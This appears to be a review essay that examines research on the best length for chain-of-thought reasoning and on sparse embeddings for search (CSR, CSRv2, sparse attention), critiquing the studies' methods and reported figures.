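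If there is a best length, training that rewards correct answers should move a model toward it. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on LeetCode programming problems, and its chains of thought became shorter as its accuracy improved. In the addition task, a model trained on solutions of all lengths shifted toward five-step solutions, the best length for problems of 24 additions.

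In *When More Is Less*, Wu and colleagues also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the best length when a model chooses among a fixed set of lengths, each with a fixed chance of success. A model whose chains start out too short should therefore learn to write longer ones, so the result doesn't imply that chains get shorter. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, cites experiments in which reinforcement learning did not reliably lengthen reasoning, while other researchers report that it usually does. The May 2025 abstract of *When More Is Less* described a "simplicity bias" towards shorter chains. The ICLR 2026 version says instead that reinforcement learning calibrates the length, which fits the theorem better.

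The choice of training data also had a large effect on addition problems, where a six-layer model trained only on solutions of the best length beat a nine-layer model trained on mixed lengths. But outside such toy tasks, nobody knows the best length in advance, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. *ShorterBetter* (2025) tries to get around this by using a model's own samples to estimate the shortest length at which it reliably answers a given prompt, and using that as a training reward.

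Length-filtered voting combines many sampled answers without any training. The usual method is a majority vote over all the answers. Wu and colleagues first group the answers by the length of their reasoning chains, then hold the vote among only the three groups whose answers agree most (those with the lowest entropy). On 100 questions from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, this beat the plain majority vote at every number of samples they tried. But a group with only one answer has zero entropy, and the published procedure sets no minimum group size, so a few stray answers can displace a large group that mostly agrees. Some of the gain may also come from selecting for agreement rather than for length, which a comparison with random groups would help test.

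### Is length the cause?

In the formula, a single wrong step ruins the answer. Wu and colleagues count checking and backtracking as more ways of dividing up a problem, so the formula doesn't account for repairing errors. Yet the self-correction paper, which has the same two first authors, is about such repairs. If a model can correct its mistakes, an extra step may remove more errors than it adds.

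Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found a similar peak but explained it differently. They trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, using penalties of different strengths to vary the length of their answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, and the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. One of the three models, Qwen3-1.7B, did as well or slightly better without a penalty.

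Nohara and colleagues also looked at the answer each model gave most often to each problem. That answer kept getting more accurate as reasoning got longer, even where the accuracy of single answers had levelled off or fallen. Longer reasoning moved the centre of the distribution towards the correct answer but made individual answers vary more. Someone who samples many answers and takes a vote may therefore want longer chains of reasoning than someone who samples once.

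This looks like a different cause from accumulated error, but the two are compatible. For example, longer chains might lower accuracy on an easy problem from 95% to 80% and raise it on a hard one from 20% to 30%, just enough to make the right answer the most common. Average accuracy would fall from 57.5% to 55%, but the most common answer would be right on both problems instead of one. Wu and colleagues' formula allows this, since the best chain length is longer for harder problems. Results for individual problems would help settle which explanation is right.

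Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, derive a best reasoning length from other assumptions, treating reasoning as a series of choices. If a model picks directly from K possible answers, its error is proportional to K^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions in which it represents the problem. If it instead takes n steps with m options each, where mⁿ = K, the error is proportional to n·m^(2/d). The error is smallest when n = (2/d) ln K. With K = 1,000 and d = 3, the relative error is 100 for a direct answer, 12.6 for five steps and 25 for twenty.

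More capable models capture more of a problem's dimensions, so d is larger and the best chain is shorter, as Wu and colleagues also found. Nadgir and colleagues say they disagree with Wu and colleagues about difficulty, because in their own theory the benefit of reasoning depends on K and d, not on chain length. But their best length does grow with K, so part of the dispute is over what "difficult" means. They criticise Wu and colleagues for assuming a particular relation between error and difficulty, but their own theory adds up the errors of the steps, so it doesn't allow for repairs either. In their tests on Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3, error was usually lowest at intermediate lengths, though the hardest AIME problems had no clear optimum.

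*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) is a more direct challenge. Its first author is Wenlong Wang, not Yifei Wang. Wang and Reid sampled many answers to the same question from each of 25 models and paired short answers with answers at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. Longer answers looked worse before pairing, with a correlation of −0.252 between length and accuracy for one Qwen3 model, but pairing almost eliminated the difference. Among 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer answers were half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500. The main exception was a set of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose longer answers were about two points more accurate. Where longer answers did better, the extra text more often consisted of checking or testing a result, while restating and elaborating made no difference.

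These findings weaken the Qwen2.5 evidence in *When More Is Less*, because the worked examples only influenced the length and a struggling model could still produce a long chain. They don't affect the results from the addition task, where the researchers set the length. They also don't contradict the main idea, which concerns how many steps a problem is divided into. Wang and Reid hold the plan fixed and vary the number of words, and Wu and colleagues argue that token counts are a poor measure of reasoning. But the importance of checking is evidence against a formula that treats errors as permanent.

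For reasoning models, the finding that a best length exists has held up better than the rule that stronger models need fewer steps. *Critical Thinking* (2025) tested models including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and found a best length for every combination of model and task. However, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning had longer best lengths than ordinary instruction-tuned ones, which counts against the rule if the reasoning models are considered more capable. Wu and colleagues define capability as how much a model can do in one step, but reasoning models may be strong because they use many steps well. The rule may still hold among models trained in the same way, such as the Qwen2.5 family. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models still have a best length or how long it is.

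## Sparse representations for search and retrieval, 2025 to 2026

In March 2025, Wang and Jegelka addressed the storage and computation needed for search in *Beyond Matryoshka*, on which Tiansheng Wen and Yifei Wang are equal first authors. A search system stores an embedding of every document and compares each query's embedding with them. NV-Embed-V2, a strong text model, represents each text with 4,096 numbers. At four bytes per number, a million documents take up about 16 gigabytes, and comparing one query with all of them takes about four billion multiplications. Keeping only the first few numbers would reduce both storage and computation, but accuracy falls because an ordinary embedding spreads its information over all of them.

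Matryoshka representations, introduced in 2022 and named after the nested Russian dolls, are embeddings trained to survive this cutting. The training loss is

loss = Σₘ cₘ · CE(Wₘ v₁:ₘ ; y),

where v₁:ₘ is the first m entries of the embedding, Wₘ a classifier that sees only those entries, y the correct label, CE the usual classification loss and cₘ a weight. With m = 8, 16, 32 and so on, every length has to work alone. OpenAI and Google both offer embeddings of this kind.

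The drawback is that the whole model needs retraining. On ImageNet, classifiers trained on the first eight entries of a frozen network's representation were right 5% of the time, compared with 67% when the network was trained too. The researchers also write that Matryoshka training lowers accuracy by about 5% at full length, but their results show almost no loss (76.80% against 76.87%).

### How CSR works

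Contrastive Sparse Representation (CSR) leaves the model frozen and trains a small network on top of it. An encoder turns the dense embedding v, with d entries, into a longer vector, usually with 4d entries. TopK then keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones:

z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(v − b_pre) + b_enc)).

A decoder approximates the original embedding as v̂ = W_dec z + b_pre, and the reconstruction loss is the squared error ‖v − v̂‖². This part is a sparse autoencoder, which interpretability researchers use to break a model's internal states into features that people can understand. Its advantage here is that CSR can use a different 32 of 16,384 entries for each text, whereas a Matryoshka embedding of length 32 uses the same 32 entries for every text.

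However, many entries are never chosen. Only chosen entries receive a training signal, so an entry that stops being chosen tends to stay unused. Researchers call such entries dead. To counter this, CSR adds two terms to the reconstruction loss. One repeats the reconstruction with 4k active entries, and the other trains dead entries to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

The last component is a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, applied to the sparse vectors. As printed, the formula matches each vector with itself, so it mainly pushes different inputs apart. For text classification and clustering, the researchers instead matched texts from the same class. Since no entry is negative, two vectors have zero similarity only if they share no active entries. The loss therefore encourages different inputs to use different entries, so fewer entries go unused.

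This loss comes from Wang's earlier work at Peking University, without Jegelka, in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Ordinary contrastive losses depend only on dot products, so rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged, and no single entry has a fixed meaning. Forbidding negative entries rules out most of these rotations. For example, rotating (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45° gives one of them a negative entry. The paper proves that the best solution is then unique, apart from the order and scale of the entries, and that each entry stands for one hidden class. The proof assumes that matching pairs come independently from the same hidden class and that every class has at least one example belonging to it alone. In experiments, about 90% of the entries were zero for any given image. Keeping the 512 most active of 2,048 entries left the image-retrieval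 score at 14.2, so embeddings could already be shortened this way without Matryoshka training.

The evidence that the loss reduces dead entries (those that are always zero) in CSR is experimental. *Beyond Matryoshka* cites the uniqueness theorem as a guarantee that CSR will use more of its entries, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Wang and colleagues point out that if there are more entries than hidden classes, the spare ones can be zero everywhere in the best solution. In one of their runs, 86 of 512 entries were dead.

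### Why sparse vectors are quick to compare

Take two vectors with 12 entries each:

| Vector | Positions stored | Values stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 3, 8 | 2, 1 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0) | 3, 10 | 1, 3 |

Only position 3 (counting from 0) appears in both lists, so the dot product is 2 × 1 = 2, which takes one multiplication instead of 12. If active positions were random, two vectors with k active entries out of h would share k²/h of them on average. For k = 32 and h = 16,384, that is one shared entry per 16 comparisons. Longer vectors overlap less, which is why CSR's searches got faster as h grew.

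Finding the overlaps also takes time, so the reduction in time is smaller than the reduction in multiplications. CSR took about as long as a Matryoshka embedding of length k, and was somewhat faster when k was small. CSR also has to store the positions of the active entries. With four-byte values and two-byte positions, 32 active entries take 192 bytes, compared with 128 for a Matryoshka embedding of length 32 and 16,384 for the full NV-Embed-V2 vector.

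### CSR's results, and how fair the comparisons were

The fairest test used ImageNet, where both methods started from the same type of network, a ResNet-50. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly by nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar stored image, and by a linear classifier.

| Active entries | Matryoshka, nearest | CSR, nearest | Matryoshka, linear | CSR, linear |
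| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 62.19 | 67.78 | 66.63 | 73.62 |
| 32 | 69.46 | 70.15 | 75.03 | 75.44 |
| 256 | 70.62 | 71.31 | 76.47 | 76.25 |

CSR is clearly better than Matryoshka at eight entries, but the gap is under a point by 32, and with a linear classifier Matryoshka scores higher from 128 entries on. Most of CSR's advantage at eight entries comes from the sparse autoencoder, which scores 67.14% on the nearest-neighbour test without the contrastive loss. CSR's clearest advantage is its short training time, about half an hour on one GPU for the extra network.

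The main text comparison is less even. The averages below cover three datasets per task, and the retrieval score is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Embedding | Active entries | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Search time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NV-Embed-V2, full | 4,096 | 88.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 | 37.6 |
| Stella, Matryoshka | 256 | 84.4 | 52.4 | 56.7 | 2.6 |
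| Sparse autoencoder alone | 32 | 83.6 | 52.8 | 50.1 | 1.0 |
| CSR | 32 | 86.5 | 55.2 | 55.6 | 1.0 |

The researchers built CSR on NV-Embed-V2 and trained it on each dataset's own training split, using class labels for classification and clustering. They compared it with general-purpose models built on other networks, for which they report no such training. Even so, Stella did better on retrieval, mainly because of SciFact, a dataset for matching scientific claims with evidence, where it scored 77.48 to CSR's 71.17. In a second test, the researchers trained CSR on three datasets per task and tested it on three others, and it again beat the Matryoshka models. This test removed the advantage of training on the same dataset, but CSR still had the stronger base model.

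The researchers also claim a 61-fold speed-up over NV-Embed-V2 at matched performance, but their table shows 37.6-fold, and they don't explain the difference. A third figure, 69-fold, refers to ImageNet. Performance isn't matched on retrieval, where CSR scores six points lower.

CSR again beat Matryoshka at matching images with captions. On MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, CSR with 256 active entries ranked the right caption in the top five 71.4% of the time, compared with 67.1% for Matryoshka and 74.4% for the full embedding. With 64 entries, both methods scored about 63%, which the researchers attribute to dead entries in CSR. They list 1.1 million trained parameters for CSR and 86 million for Matryoshka. But in this test they had first fine-tuned CSR's base model on the same data for 50 epochs, so the difference in the amount of training was much smaller than these counts suggest.

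### CSRv2: two active entries

CSR performs much worse with only two or four active entries. Guo and colleagues found that more than 80% of its entries were dead at k = 2. CSRv2, their successor to CSR, makes three changes.

The first is to reduce k gradually. The number of active entries starts at 64 and falls linearly to the target over the first 70% of training, so that many entries learn something before the competition among them gets severe. The second is a supervised contrastive loss, which uses labels to match images of the same class, or a query with its relevant document. The third is to fine-tune the underlying model as well.

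Guo and colleagues compared the methods using the same text model, e5-Mistral-7B, and the same data. The table includes CSRv2-linear, which leaves the model frozen. Scores are averages over 41 datasets, and the full 4,096-entry embedding scores 69.99.

| Active entries | Matryoshka | CSR | CSRv2-linear | CSRv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 61.47 | 66.68 | 67.58 | 68.08 |
| 16 | 51.85 | 61.38 | 63.73 | 65.22 |
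| 4 | 40.83 | 52.94 | 58.62 | 61.01 |
| 2 | 33.81 | 44.17 | 53.25 | 58.34 |

Matryoshka performed much worse even with the same model and data, which removes the main objection to the earlier text results. At k = 2, CSRv2 scores 14 points higher than CSR, and the share of dead entries falls to about 20%.

Dead entries were probably not the main problem, though. Gradual reduction accounted for most of their revival, but on its own it raised the score by only 1.2 points, while supervision alone raised it by 4.9. Together they raised it by 9.1, so reviving entries seems to help mostly when training also uses labels. Guo and colleagues describe the original CSR as self-supervised, but its text experiments had already used class labels, so some of the gain from supervision may not be new.

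CSRv2 is also weaker at retrieval than the averages suggest. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a stronger model, CSRv2 at k = 2 kept most of the classification score (76.2 out of 85.8) but less than half of the retrieval score (23.9 out of 58.4). Two active entries seem to capture the broad topic but lose the detail. In a test on banking queries, they identified a query's broad group, out of eight, 88% of the time, but its specific type, out of 77, only 17% of the time. With 64 entries, the retrieval score rose to 55.6. On medical texts it had not trained on, CSRv2's average retrieval score with 32 entries was 58.3, compared with 39.0 for Matryoshka and 61.3 for the full embedding.

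With CSRv2 at k = 2, searching a million documents was about 300 times faster than with the full embedding. This excludes the time a large model needs to embed each new query, so users would notice a smaller improvement. A comparison at equal memory also unduly favors CSRv2 because it counts 64 active one-bit entries as 64 bits and omits their positions. Storing each position among 16,384 takes 14 bits, which adds 896 bits.

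Part of the appeal of CSR is that it can convert existing embeddings, as can CSRv2-linear. Fine-tuning changes the model, so users must embed every stored document again. For the text models, "full finetuning" means LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model instead of all its weights, but this still required a server with eight large GPUs. At k = 64, fine-tuning adds only half a point, so it is hard to justify unless k is very small.

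### Single-meaning features and robustness

The sparse-embedding papers contain little about safety. CSR's impact statement highlights no specific societal consequence, and CSRv2's ethics statement mentions bias, fairness and privacy only in general terms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to the subject in an earlier joint paper, *Beyond Interpretability*, where they asked whether monosemantic features, which each have a single meaning, make models more robust as well as easier to understand. Qi Zhang and Yifei Wang are equal first authors, and Jegelka and Yisen Wang are the last two.

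They trained linear classifiers on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, after replacing up to 90% of the labels with random wrong ones. Even at 90%, a classifier can still learn, because 10% of the images in each class keep the right label while each wrong label appears on less than 1%. With clean labels, ordinary contrastive features scored 66.8% and non-negative ones 66.7%. With 90% wrong labels, ordinary features scored 34.4%, non-negative ones 48.1%, and features from a sparse autoencoder 45.9%.

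The robustness gain is large, but it may not come from features having single meanings. Both alternatives also make features sparse, which could itself limit overfitting. The researchers did find that correctly classified images relied on more single-meaning features. But they judged whether a feature has a single meaning by how often the images that activate it share a class, and a feature that scores well on this measure would help to recognise that class anyway.

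Their theory doesn't settle the matter. It compares a pure feature, x₁, with a mixed one, x₁ − x₂, when the task is to tell which of the two numbers is larger. The mixed feature separates the classes better when the labels are clean, but according to the theorem, the pure one does once at least 25% of labels are wrong. However, the theorem measures separation as |μ₀ − μ₁|/(σ₀σ₁), where μ and σ are each class's mean and standard deviation, and this value halves if the feature is doubled. Fisher's standard criterion, (μ₀ − μ₁)²/(σ₀² + σ₁²), doesn't change when the feature is rescaled. By that criterion, the mixed feature still separates the classes better, with about twice the pure feature's score at 30% noise.

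Zhang and colleagues also tested whether sparse updates preserve a chatbot's safety training, which fine-tuning often erodes. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary LoRA and with a version that sets negative intermediate values to zero, then used an automatic judge to score how harmful the answers were. After training on film-review sentiment, the harm score rose from 4.83 to 7.90 with LoRA but fell to 3.53 with the sparse version. After training on Dolly, a set of general instructions, the scores were almost the same (6.12 and 6.04), so the benefit depends on the training data. The experiment measured how sparse the updates were but did not test whether they had single meanings.

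### Sparse features in attention

In the last of the joint papers, presented at ICLR 2026, Xie and colleagues apply TopK inside a language model. In attention, the model compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens, much as a search engine compares a query with documents. For n tokens and vectors of length d, the comparisons take about n²d operations. If each query and key keeps only k active entries, the number falls to about n²k²/d. With d = 128 and k = 16, this is a 64-fold reduction.

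The GPT-2 and Qwen3 models that the researchers trained this way ran at most about 2.5 times as fast. In a separate speed test of attention, with 65,000 tokens and vectors of length 256, the gain was more than tenfold. One reason the models gained so much less than 64-fold is that attention has a second step, which uses the scores to combine the tokens' value vectors. These vectors stay dense, and combining them takes about as many operations as the original comparisons. Eliminating the comparisons entirely would therefore remove only about half the operations, which is consistent with the 49% reduction that Xie and colleagues report. Halving the operations would not explain a tenfold gain, so either that test timed only the comparisons or the sparse version also saved time in other ways, for example by moving less data. The researchers suggest that the method could extend a context of one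 million tokens to 64 million with similar computation, but that would require savings in the second step too. GPUs also handle sparse multiplication less efficiently, and dense attention remained competitive below about 4,000 tokens.

Sparse attention reduced quality only slightly. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch with k = 16, averaged 38.9% on five language tests, compared with 39.4% for dense attention. It ran 2.3 times as fast as dense attention on a context of 128,000 tokens. Halving the length of the queries and keys instead was slightly faster still but lowered the average to 36.7%. Fine-tuning can also convert existing models to sparse attention. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 88.0% on school mathematics problems after this conversion, and 89.1% after the same fine-tuning with dense attention.
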